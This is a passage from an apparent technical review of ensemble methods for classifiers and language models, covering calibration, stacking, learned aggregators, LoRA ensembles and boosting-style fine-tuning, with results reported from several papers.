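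A member with two reliable and three spurious cues is wrong if all three spurious cues indicate the same wrong label, because that label then has three points to the correct label's two. If two spurious cues indicate one wrong label and the third indicates the other wrong label, the first wrong label ties with the correct one. Lin and colleagues count ties as half right and get an expected accuracy of 1 − 5p³/27, or 86.5% at p = 0.9.

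Averaging this member with another that uses two other reliable cues and three other spurious ones raises accuracy to 97.3%. The correct label now has at least four points, so a wrong label wins outright only if at least five of the six spurious cues indicate it, which is rare. The proportion of spurious cues hasn't changed, but each one has a smaller share of the total. The usual approach to robustness instead tries to stop models from using spurious cues at all.

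The calculation assumes unlimited training data, members with similar confidence and cues that fail independently. It also assumes that the two members share no cues. If they share one reliable and one spurious cue, the ensemble's predicted accuracy falls to 94.6%. If one member is much weaker, for instance because it has learned no reliable cues, the ensemble can do worse than the stronger member alone.

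Independence is probably the hardest of these assumptions to meet with text. Moving from product reviews to tweets changes length, spelling and vocabulary at once, so cues based on these features may fail on the same examples.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea with small networks that classified handwritten digits. Each image also contained 32 coloured patches, and in the training data the colour of every patch matched the digit. In the test data, each patch took a random colour with probability 0.8. In a second version, all 32 patches had the same colour, so there was only one spurious cue. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random starting weights.

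| Members | Accuracy with 32 separate cues | Accuracy with one cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

An ensemble of 16 networks gained more than 15 points over a single network when there were separate cues to learn. When there was only one cue, all the members learned the same thing and the ensemble gained nothing. Language models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same features, so they may pick up less varied cues than these networks, which started from random weights.

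### Overconfident members

One member can also dominate an average if it is much more confident than its accuracy justifies. Suppose two members give a positive review a 0.70 probability of being positive, and a third gives it 0.05. The average is 0.48, so the ensemble returns "negative" although two members were right. With only two members on a yes-or-no task, the ensemble always gives the answer of the member whose probability is further from 0.5.

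Neural networks are often overconfident. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain that a large network can memorise its training labels and then keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its weights. Larger weights make the probabilities more extreme without making the answers any better. The problem is worse if the ensemble adds up raw scores, which have no upper limit, instead of probabilities. If one member's scores are large enough, the sum reproduces that member's answers.

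Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrate each member before averaging. They use a variant of temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores z by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z/T).

A T above 1 makes a member's probabilities less extreme without changing its top answer. Kumar and colleagues choose each member's T so that its average confidence on held-out in-distribution data equals its accuracy there. If this gives T = 3 for the third review classifier, its probability for "positive" rises from 0.05 to 0.27. The average rises to 0.56, so the ensemble returns "positive".

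Each calibrated ensemble combined two models, one with ordinary training and one with training meant to make it more robust to distribution shift. Across 11 natural shifts, all in images or satellite measurements, the ensembles averaged 74.5% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the ordinary ones. The ensembles were also the most accurate in distribution, at 90.3%, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary models.

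The ensemble did not beat its robust member on three further datasets, two of them text, where a spurious cue reversed its meaning. In one version of MNLI, words such as "never" are associated with the contradiction label in the training data and with the other labels in the shifted data. On the worst group of examples, the ordinary member scored 65.5%, the robust member scored 77.4%, and the ensemble fell in between. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts this, assuming that the two members' outputs are independent once the label is known. If a cue disappears, the ordinary member contributes little and the robust member's output determines the prediction, but if the cue reverses, the ordinary member pushes the average towards the wrong label.

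Over all 14 datasets, the calibrated ensemble averaged 74.7% on shifted data, compared with 73.1% without calibration. Weighting the members to maximise in-distribution accuracy gave only 72.1%. Calibration therefore improved the ensemble, but on average gave it no meaningful advantage over its best member, the robust model, which reached 74.6% alone.

Calibration on in-distribution data also doesn't carry over fully to shifted data. After calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 points in distribution and 11.3 points under shift for the ordinary members, compared with 2.3 and 6.8 points for the robust members. On satellite data from Africa, the ordinary member was 6 points more confident than the robust one but about 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still did slightly better than both.

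Lin and colleagues saw the same problem with CLIP, an OpenAI image model. After they fine-tuned and calibrated it on ImageNet, its confidence on a set of difficult images was still above 60%, while its accuracy was below 40%. Their method, BANG (balanced averaging), is meant to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning. It uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct label from 1 to, for example, 0.9, and Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels. BANG then averages the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the untuned model, which produces a single model rather than an ensemble of outputs.

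On five shifted versions of ImageNet, BANG averaged 64.9%, while the same kind of merge with an ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 63.0%. Lower confidence may not explain the whole difference, because Mixup also made the fine-tuned model itself more accurate under shift. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and only reduced its share in the merge. This gave 64.1%, but they picked the best share for each shifted test set, which probably inflates the result.

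Calibrating members separately helps most when they are very different. According to Kumar and colleagues, earlier work found no benefit for members that differ mainly in their random seed. Separate calibration can also leave the ensemble underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that if the members and the ensemble are all well calibrated, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. This is because the highest probability in an average is never greater than the average of the members' highest probabilities. An ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members are on average must therefore be underconfident.

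In the voting example, suppose the three independent members, each right 70% of the time, also give their answers a probability of 0.70. Their averaged prediction is then right 78.4% of the time, but its mean confidence is only 61.6%.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the alternative of fitting one temperature for all the members together so that their averaged output is well calibrated. A shared temperature can't correct one member's excess confidence relative to the others, so it probably works better for members that differ only in their seed than for a mixed pool.

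## How an aggregator is built and trained

Aggregators range from rules with no fitted parameters to neural networks with thousands of weights. A temperature is a single parameter fitted to labelled examples. An aggregator with more fitted parameters can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labelled data and relies more on new data resembling the data it was fitted to. The amounts of data in the table are rough guides for a task with two or three labels and an ensemble of up to about ten members.

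| Aggregator | What it takes in | What it fits | Labelled examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Members' labels | Nothing | None |
| Averaging | Members' probabilities | Nothing | None |
| Accuracy weights | Members' labels | One number per member | Dozens to hundreds |
| Greedy selection | Members' probabilities | Which models to include, and how often | Hundreds |
| Linear or logistic combiner | Members' probabilities | A weight for each combination of member and label | Hundreds, or far more with many labels |
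| Boosted trees | Members' probabilities and any other features | Hundreds of small decision trees | Thousands |
| Neural network with input-dependent weights | Members' probabilities | The network's own weights | Hundreds to thousands |

### From votes to fitted weights

A majority vote and a plain average give a weak member as much influence as a strong one. Weighting the votes by accuracy corrects this. *StackingNet* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical result that, with two labels and independent errors, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). Members that are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time get weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weaker ones still outvote the strongest when they agree. If the strongest member is right 90% of the time, its weight is 2.20, which is more than the other two combined, so it decides every vote.

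Estimating each member's accuracy takes relatively few labels. With 100 labelled examples, the estimate for a member that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish that member from one at 60%, but not from one at 78%.

It is even possible to estimate accuracy without labels, from how often members agree. Code the two answers as +1 and −1, and suppose that both labels are equally common and that errors are independent once the label is known. The covariance between the answers of members i and j is then (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). If the covariances are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C, then

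(2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which gives A an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. It assumes that most members beat random guessing, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same covariances. The independence assumption is harder to meet. Members fine-tuned from one base model often agree because they make the same mistakes, and the formula then overrates them.

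Greedy selection, which Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2004, suits large pools. It starts with the model that scores best on held-out labelled data. At each step it tries adding every model in the pool to the average and keeps the addition that helps most. Suppose model A scores 92%, B 91% and C 90%, but A and B average to 92.4% while A and C average to 93.1%. The procedure adds C, although B is better on its own. If it can add the same model more than once, the number of times it does so sets that model's weight in the average. With 1,000 models and 50 steps, it tests about 50,000 candidate averages on the same labelled examples, so some additions may improve the score only by chance.

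A logistic combiner is an ordinary classifier that takes the members' probabilities as inputs. With five members and three labels there are 15 inputs, and the combiner fits 15 weights and a constant for each label, 48 numbers in all. Unlike averaging, it can discount one member's "neutral" while keeping that member's "positive" and "negative", or correct a bias that all the members share. But for the bank requests, which have 77 possible labels, a combiner with the same five members would have to fit nearly 30,000 numbers.

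Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They can learn conditional rules, such as relying on one member for short texts and another for long ones. They also accept inputs other than the members' predictions.

### Stacking and out-of-fold predictions

Any aggregator that fits something needs to learn from predictions like those the members will make on new texts. Their predictions on their own training examples are not like that, because a large model can memorise those examples. Stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, avoids the problem as follows:

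1. Divide the labelled examples into, say, five equal folds.
2. For each fold, fine-tune every member on the other four folds and record its probabilities for the fold left out.
3. Collect the records. Every example now has a prediction from each member, made by a copy that did not train on that example. These are called out-of-fold predictions.
4. Train the aggregator to predict the true labels from the out-of-fold predictions.
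5. Fine-tune each member again on all the examples, and use these final versions with the aggregator.

With this method, five members need 30 fine-tuning runs instead of five. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to fine-tune the members on one part of the data and train the aggregator on the rest, but the members then have less training data.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without this precaution. Member A has memorised its training reviews, while member B has fewer adjustable weights and fits them less closely. The figures are the probabilities that each member assigns to the label "positive".

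| True label | A, trained on the review | B, trained on the review | A, out-of-fold | B, out-of-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Positive | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Positive | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Suppose the aggregator is a weighted average of the two members, fitted to minimise squared error. If it is fitted on the memorised predictions, A looks almost perfect and gets all the weight. The ensemble then behaves like A, which labels only four of the six reviews correctly when it hasn't trained on them. If it is fitted on the out-of-fold predictions, the best weights are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, and the weighted average gets all six right.

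In *Regularized Neural Ensemblers*, Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) used their pool of stored text classifiers to compare the usual practice of training members and aggregator on separate data with training both on all the labelled data. They measured log loss on test data, relative to the best single member chosen on separate validation data. Sharing the data raised the loss of greedy selection from 0.69 to 0.75, even though the members had more examples to learn from. Choosing a single model by its fit to its own training data was worse still, at 1.28. But one neural aggregator did slightly better with shared data, at 0.74 instead of 0.76.

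Out-of-fold predictions show how members behave on new examples from the same source. On data from another source, the members' relative strengths may change, which can make the fitted weights wrong.

### StackingNet

StackingNet is designed for cases with few labels. For classification it takes only the members' labels and fits one weight per member, which cannot be negative. Its training objective has a part for labelled examples, the usual log loss, and a part for unlabelled ones:

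Σⱼ wⱼ × [1 if member j disagrees with the combined answer, otherwise 0].

Minimising this sum moves weight towards members that usually agree with the weighted majority. Another term keeps the sum of the weights close to 1. StackingNet can also train on the unlabelled part alone, but then a mistake that most members share counts in favour of the members that make it.

Li and colleagues tested StackingNet on eight datasets of questions and short texts, using stored answers from ten language models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The models answered from prompts, without fine-tuning for the tasks. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, averaged 71.2% across the eight datasets for a majority vote, 72.0% for StackingNet without labels, and 72.7% for StackingNet with labels for 10% of the examples. The best single model on each dataset, chosen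 using the test data, averaged 73.0%. StackingNet with labels beat that model on five of the eight datasets, by at most 0.8 points, and lost by 4.5 points on a set of law-school entrance questions where every model scored close to chance.

A logistic combiner given the same labels averaged 70.1%. Most of its deficit relative to StackingNet comes from one dataset of toxic comments, where it scored exactly 50%, the same as random guessing. On the other seven datasets it trailed StackingNet by 0.7 points.

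Ruling out negative weights matters most when labels are very scarce. Li and colleagues also combined ten image-and-text models that rated faces on a scale from 1 to 7, using 14 labelled images for training. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 1.64. Requiring non-negative weights cut this to 0.61, and StackingNet's version for ratings, which also adds a non-negative constant, reached 0.51. Without the constraint, regression can fit a handful of examples by giving one model a large positive weight and a similar model a large negative one, and these weights fail on new images.

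All the classification tests were in distribution, since the labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test examples. Li and colleagues tested a shift only once, on ratings of research papers, by training StackingNet on ten papers from the previous year's conference. They report that these older labels also worked well, but a one-year difference at the same conference is a mild shift.

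### Weights that depend on the input

A fixed weight can't reflect the fact that a member may be reliable on some texts and unreliable on others. The Regularized Neural Ensembler is a small neural network that calculates new weights for every input. It takes in the members' predictions z₁ to z_M and returns

Σₘ θₘ(z) zₘ,

where the weights θₘ(z) are positive and add up to 1. The network never reads the text, so it has to infer from the pattern of predictions which members to rely on. A second version, the stacking mode, produces the answer directly. It takes the members' probabilities for one label, turns them into a score, and repeats this for every label with the same network. The number of weights to fit therefore doesn't grow with the number of labels.

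Such a network can easily overfit. If one member happens to do best on the labelled examples, the network may give it nearly all the weight, and the ensemble becomes little more than that member. Pineda Arango and colleagues prevent this by dropping whole members at random during training. At each step, they drop each member with probability 0.75, setting all its predictions to zero and giving it no weight. They multiply the remaining predictions by four to keep the total at the same scale. With 100 members, about 25 remain at each step. Because the member that does best is usually absent, the network has to learn how to combine the others as well. After training, the network uses all the members.

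Pineda Arango and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case with uncorrelated members, dropping members stops the variance between predictions from vanishing when one member is nearly perfect. In practice, moderate drop rates generally gave a lower loss than no dropping, but very high rates were harmful. Without dropping, some members had weights close to 1.

The text results come from the pool of stored text classifiers, which includes versions of BERT, BART and GPT-2. The table gives log loss and error rate as multiples of those of the single member that performed best on validation data.

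| Aggregator | Log loss | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of 50 random models | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Average of the 5 best models | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average of the 50 best models | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Greedy selection | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Neural ensembler, weighted average | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Neural ensembler, stacking mode | 0.76 | 0.95 |

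The error rate fell from 8.7% for the best single member to between 8.2% and 8.3% for the better ensembles. Averaging the five best models made about as few errors as any trained method, so training an aggregator barely improved the labels on these datasets. Training improved the predicted probabilities much more, with greedy selection doing as well as the neural network. Boosted trees matched the log loss of both methods but made slightly more errors than the best single member.

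The neural ensembler had a clearer advantage on image tasks with many labels. On one group of image datasets, its stacking mode made 39% fewer errors than the best single model, while XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, made more than three times as many. The trees receive a separate input for every combination of member and label, so they can overfit much more easily. Each of these text and image tests used training, validation and test data from the same dataset.

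### Members with different specialities

*Regularized Neural Ensemblers* assumes that all members learned the same task from the same data. *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise* (Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2023) instead combines models each trained for a different domain. Its method, Fusion of Experts, requires labelled examples from every domain. For classification, a small neural network called the fuser predicts the label from all the members' probabilities. For text generation, the fuser takes in the members' internal representations of the text and predicts which member to use.

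The classification version of the fuser beat plain averaging on images. Wang and colleagues trained 20 members on overlapping parts of an image collection, so that each classified some kinds of object better than others. The members scored 50.0% on average, combining all 20 by plain averaging scored 76.6%, and the fuser scored 82.1%. Always choosing the member that had trained on the right kind of object would have scored 87.6%.

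They also used the version of the fuser that chooses one member to combine four existing sentiment classifiers, for financial tweets, poems, auditors' reports and general reviews. It picked the right classifier for 99.1% of the texts and scored 91.9% overall, against 79.4% for the best single member. That margin probably exaggerates the gain from combining knowledge of sentiment, because the classifiers seem to have incompatible label sets. The classifier for financial tweets, which also has a "neutral" label, scored 0.4% on the reviews, where guessing between two labels would score about 50%. The fuser mostly had to recognise which dataset a text came from, and it could do so from the internal representations of any one of the four models.

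In nearly all the experiments, the fuser was trained on the same domains it was tested on, so the test data were out-of-distribution for most members but not for the fuser. The exception is an experiment with 15 general language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues removed five subjects from the fuser's training data and tested it on those. Its average accuracy on the five was 60.4%, compared with 61.9% when training included them. The average member scored 50.6%, and the best member for each subject averaged 63.7%.

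So the fuser chose nearly as well on the new subjects. But the shift was small, because training still included closely related subjects. For example, it left out US and European history but kept world history, and left out clinical knowledge but kept college and professional medicine. Wang and colleagues don't report the best single model's score on the five removed subjects. Over the whole test, with every subject in training, the fuser scored 49.9% and the best single model 47.4%.

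### A current pipeline for checking company reports

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives boosted trees both the members' probabilities and a representation of the text. The International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are accounting rules for company reports. The task is to decide whether a paragraph from a report complies with a given rule, fails to comply, or is unrelated to it.

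The pipeline works in four steps:

1. A search model matches each of 4,000 paragraphs, taken from 329 mostly Canadian filings, with the five most similar rules. This gives 20,000 pairs.
2. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each return a label and three probabilities for every pair. They agree on 11,161 pairs, and human analysts labelled 8,837 of the rest.
3. A version of BERT adapted to financial text converts each pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content.
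4. Boosted trees take in the embedding and 29 numbers about the three models' answers, including their probabilities and whether they agree, and predict the human label.

The three language models never trained on the human labels, so the aggregator can use their predictions directly. The folds here are for testing the trees, which train on four fifths of the human-labelled pairs and predict the remaining fifth. The measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving more weight to common labels.

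| Method | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.687 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.713 |
| Majority vote | 0.671 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.672 |
| Boosted trees, models' answers only | 0.727 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, text only | 0.755 |
| Boosted trees, models' answers and embedding | 0.808 |
| The same after a search for better settings | 0.817 |

GPT-4.1 labelled 95.5% of these pairs "not complied", while the analysts chose that label for 15.8%. A vote gives GPT-4.1 the same influence as the other models and scores below Gemini. The trees can learn to give its "not complied" labels less weight, but without the embedding they gain only 1.4 points over Gemini. Adding the embedding gains another 8.1 points.

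Akasukpe and colleagues conclude that the content of a pair determines which model to rely on. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that the embedding lets the trees classify the text themselves, using thousands of human labels that the language models never saw. BERT fine-tuned on the same labels, without input from the language models, beats all three. The relevant margin for a comparison with plain fine-tuning is therefore the 6.2 points over BERT, not the 10.4 points over Gemini. A score for the trees with only the embedding would help separate the two explanations, but Akasukpe and colleagues don't report one.

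Akasukpe and colleagues balanced the folds by label but did not keep pairs from the same company filing together, so the folds do not test performance on unseen filings. On average, a filing supplies about 27 of the 8,837 pairs, and a single paragraph supplies about two. When the trees classify a pair, they have usually trained on others from the same filing and often on one with the same paragraph, which the embedding could help them recognise. The 0.817 may therefore be too high for a company whose reports are new to the system. Putting all the pairs from each filing in the same fold would test this.

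The test set also favours a trained aggregator, because it contains only pairs on which the language models disagreed. On pairs where the models were unanimous, the trees' labels matched theirs with a weighted F1 of 0.624. No human labelled those pairs, so it is unclear whether the trees or the language models were right more often. But the trees had never trained on unanimous pairs, so these pairs were out-of-distribution for them.

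### Free-text answers

Two good summaries of the same article may share no sentences, so voting over complete texts rarely works. One solution is to choose a single member's answer, as Wang and colleagues did with six summarising models, each fine-tuned on a different kind of document. The fuser chose the right model for 99.1% of the documents. It averaged 23.7 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs with a reference summary, compared with 12.0 for the best single model. As with sentiment, the fuser's training data had included every kind of document.

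An aggregator can also rank the answers after all the members have responded. LLM-Blender, a system from 2023, uses one trained model to compare answers in pairs and a second to write a new answer from the best of them. Rewriting can combine correct parts of different responses, but it can also introduce new mistakes, and the extra model has to read several long texts. Another method is to combine the members' probabilities for each token as they write, which is simplest when they share a vocabulary.

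*LLM-TOPLA* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2024) trained combiners for both short and long answers. For multiple-choice questions, a small neural network takes in each model's probabilities for the options and predicts the correct one. When the answer is a number or a word, as in mathematics problems, each model answers several times. The share of its attempts that give an answer serves as its probability for that answer, and the same kind of network combines the shares. For longer texts, one language model summarises the models' answers, and a second, trained model writes the final response.

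On MMLU, Tekin and colleagues report 2.2% higher accuracy than Mixtral, a strong open model at the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report a 2.1% improvement over an earlier ensemble. On XSum, which pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries, they report a gain of more than 38 on ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with the reference. The combiner was trained on the task but the ensemble's members were general-purpose models, so much of this gain may come from learning to write in the style of the reference summaries, which a single fine-tuned model could also do.

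## Ensembles built from one base model

The easiest ensemble to build consists of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Building it only requires repeating the fine-tuning, and with LoRA the extra members take up almost no storage. Getting the members to make different mistakes is difficult because they all start from the same pretrained weights and usually learn from the same examples.

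### How the members come to differ

Changing the fine-tuning seed changes the order of the training examples, so the weights are updated differently during training. It also changes the starting values of any new weights, such as the final layer that turns BERT's features into labels.

LoRA members also start with different random values in the adapter matrix A. Since B starts at zero, this makes no difference to their first answers, but it does affect their training. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole adapted matrix, W₀ + BA. The gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero, so the first training step changes only B. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, B becomes −ηGAᵀ and the adapter adds

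BA = −ηGAᵀA.

Full fine-tuning would have changed the matrix by −ηG. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of that change that lies in r random directions, which are different for each member. When r is 8 and the matrix has 1,024 columns, two members' directions are nearly orthogonal.

In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) tested two sources of randomness separately, the data order and the starting values, on a set of commonsense questions. Ensembles worked with either one alone, but the data order seemed to contribute more.

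Bagging varies the members by training each one on its own random sample of the data. A common version draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, so each member sees about 63% of them, some more than once. The drawback is that every member learns from fewer distinct examples. Members can also have different hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the adapter's rank r. Boosting trains the members one after another, with each member's training focused on the earlier ones' mistakes.

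All these methods have to overcome the similarity that comes from starting with the same base model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that the gain from ensembling could disappear when they strongly penalised members for departing from the base model's outputs, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. Keeping a single model close to the base can make it more robust, but doing this to every member of an ensemble makes them more alike.

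### Early evidence from question answering

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a competition in answering questions by copying a span of text from a passage. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets, and the organisers tested them on twelve others, including questions about biomedical papers, film plots and school textbooks. They scored the systems by F1, which here measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one.

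Only one team entered a homogeneous ensemble. Its system, CLER, combined three BERT-large models with different seeds and averaged 66.1 on the unseen datasets. The organisers' single BERT-large scored 61.8, but the 4.3-point difference is not all due to ensembling, because CLER also had an extra layer of specialised sub-networks and was also trained on natural language inference. Fisch and colleagues describe the gains teams reported from ensembling as modest.

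Changing the base model made a bigger difference. Three entries that used XLNet, a newer pretrained model at the time, scored between 69.0 and 70.8 without an ensemble. The winning entry combined XLNet with a second base model, ERNIE 2.0, and reached 72.5.

### LoRA ensembles

LoRA later made ensembles of much larger models practical. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained five adapters for LLaMA-13b, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions and averaged their predicted probabilities. The base model takes up 25 GB and each adapter only 30 MB, so a computer can load the base model once and swap adapters in about a tenth of a second.

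On data like the training data, the ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than their average member. Each added member helped less as the ensembles grew from 5 to 20, as expected when errors are correlated. Methods that use less compute to get several predictions did worse. When only the final layer of each member was trained, the ensemble scored 52% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 83% for the LoRA ensemble. Using one adapter and randomly switching off some of its inputs for each prediction barely improved on a single model.

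Ensembling mainly improved the predicted probabilities on out-of-distribution data. When Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph fine-tuned a model on CommonsenseQA and tested it on MMLU's exam questions, it lost some of its earlier knowledge. The ensemble did not prevent this, although its log loss and calibration were better than the average member's. Ensembles could also remain overconfident on in-distribution data. After training on only 411 questions from MMLU's science and engineering subjects, the ensemble answered 41% of new questions from those subjects correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 40 percentage points.

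Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, ran a similar experiment with Mistral-7b. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble members became overconfident after a few passes through the data, but they were often confident about different answers, so the ensemble's log loss rose much less than the members' log loss. Balabanov and Linander found no significant difference between the ensemble and its average member on two small sets of MMLU questions.

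They also tested whether disagreement between members can identify unfamiliar data. After training on CommonsenseQA, the members disagreed more on MMLU questions than on new CommonsenseQA questions, though the levels of disagreement overlapped considerably. But after training on MMLU's science questions, they disagreed more on new questions from the same subjects than on CommonsenseQA or social science questions. Disagreement may therefore reflect how hard a question is for the model more than how far it is from the training data.

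*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested adapters for a medical image-and-text model that differed only in their random seed. They scored between 77.6% and 87.2% on questions about chest X-rays from a familiar source, and between 52% and 92% on X-rays from another source. Averaging their probabilities did not match the best adapter and gave no benefit on the new source. But the study's main single adapter scored 91.4% there, near the top of the range, so it was a much harder baseline to beat than a randomly chosen seed would have been.

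In the same study, a single adapter with temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on the new source to 3.6 points, lower than the ensemble's. The scaling apparently used 129 labelled examples from the new source, which many users would not have. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) offers another alternative, a single probabilistic adapter. After training on one set of science questions, it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on five of six shifted datasets, with a lead of at most 1.5 points. Its reported out-of-distribution results are comparable to or better than those of ensembles, and it uses a fraction of the resources.

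### Training each member on earlier mistakes

Independent fine-tuning runs differ only by chance. *EnsemW2S* instead makes them differ deliberately, with a version of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, adapted to text generation. The members, which the paper calls weak experts, all start from the same base model and learn from the same labelled questions:

1. Give every token in the correct answers the same weight.
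2. Draw a random sample of tokens, with heavily weighted tokens more likely to appear, and fine-tune a new expert to predict only those.
3. Calculate the expert's error, ε, as the total weight of the tokens it predicts wrongly.
4. Stop if ε is no lower than ε₀, the error of the base model before fine-tuning.
5. Otherwise, give the expert a voting weight α and multiply the weight of each token it got wrong by e^α. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

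The voting weight is

α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)).

Suppose the base model gets 60% of the tokens wrong and the first expert gets 40% wrong. Then α is 0.81, and the weight of each token the expert got wrong rises by a factor of 2.25. Those tokens then hold 60% of the total weight instead of 40%. A second expert that made exactly the same mistakes would have an error of 60%, no better than the base model, and training would stop. This holds for any ε and ε₀, so every new expert has to correct some of the previous one's mistakes. If the second expert's weighted error is 50%, its α is 0.41 and it has half the first one's influence.

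The second part of the formula is new. The usual version of AdaBoost for many labels uses log(c − 1), where c is the number of labels. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log(c − 1) is 11.5, which would make the experts' weights almost equal.

To answer a new question, the ensemble uses these weights to average the experts' next-token probabilities, samples a token, adds it to every expert's input and repeats. On multiple-choice questions, it then selects the option closest to the generated answer. A validation set drawn from the training distribution determines the number of experts, up to five.

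The paper proves that a bound on the training error falls exponentially as experts are added, if each expert beats the base model and the tokens are independent. It also gives a bound for new data, but only if that data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so the support for out-of-distribution robustness comes from experiments.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The datasets were ARC (school science), QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another), Math-MC (mathematics) and the mathematics parts of MMLU. The researchers used Math-MC's own difficulty ratings to separate easy questions from hard ones. For ARC and QuaRTz, they rated each question by the errors of a small model that had not trained on it. The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-weight model and for a single 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the same labelled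 questions.

| Test | First 3B expert alone | Ensemble of 3B experts | One 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, in-distribution | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| QuaRTz, in-distribution | 81.3% | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Math-MC, in-distribution | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Easy Math-MC to MMLU elementary | 71.4% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
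| Easy Math-MC to MMLU high school | 50.0% | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Easy Math-MC to MMLU college | 33.0% | 37.0% | 44.0% |

The ensemble beat the first expert in every row, by 2 to 4 points in distribution and 1 to 4 points under shift. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 6 points. The paper also reports a gain of about 4 points on hard Math-MC questions, but the table leaves them out because the paper gives two conflicting scores for the single model, 33.0% and 50.2%. Some of the shifted test sets are small. MMLU's college mathematics set, for example, has 100 questions, so the ensemble's gain there is four more correct answers.

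The ensemble scored 1 to 2 points higher than the single 7B model on all three in-distribution tests. On the out-of-distribution tests, it was slightly ahead on two, slightly behind on two and 7 points behind on college mathematics.

The gains also depend on the voting weights. With five equally weighted experts, the 3B ensemble fell below the single model on QuaRTz, scoring 76.0% both in distribution and on hard questions, and roughly matched it on hard ARC and Math-MC questions. Later experts train mainly on tokens that earlier ones got wrong, so they are probably weaker overall and lower the ensemble's accuracy when they count as much as the first. The equal-weight version also always had five experts, whereas the main version could use fewer if that gave better validation accuracy. It remains unknown how five ordinary fine-tuned models with different seeds would have done.

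The ensemble's answers can also be used to train a single model, which then runs without the ensemble. A 7B model trained on labelled easy QuaRTz questions and the ensemble's answers to unlabelled hard ones scored 85.7% on other hard questions. The same model scored 83.3% when a single expert supplied the answers to the hard training questions, and 87.5% when it was trained on the correct answers.

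### Reward models and shared errors

A reward model scores a text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts in which people have marked the better one. They use its scores to select the best of a language model's answers or to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers.

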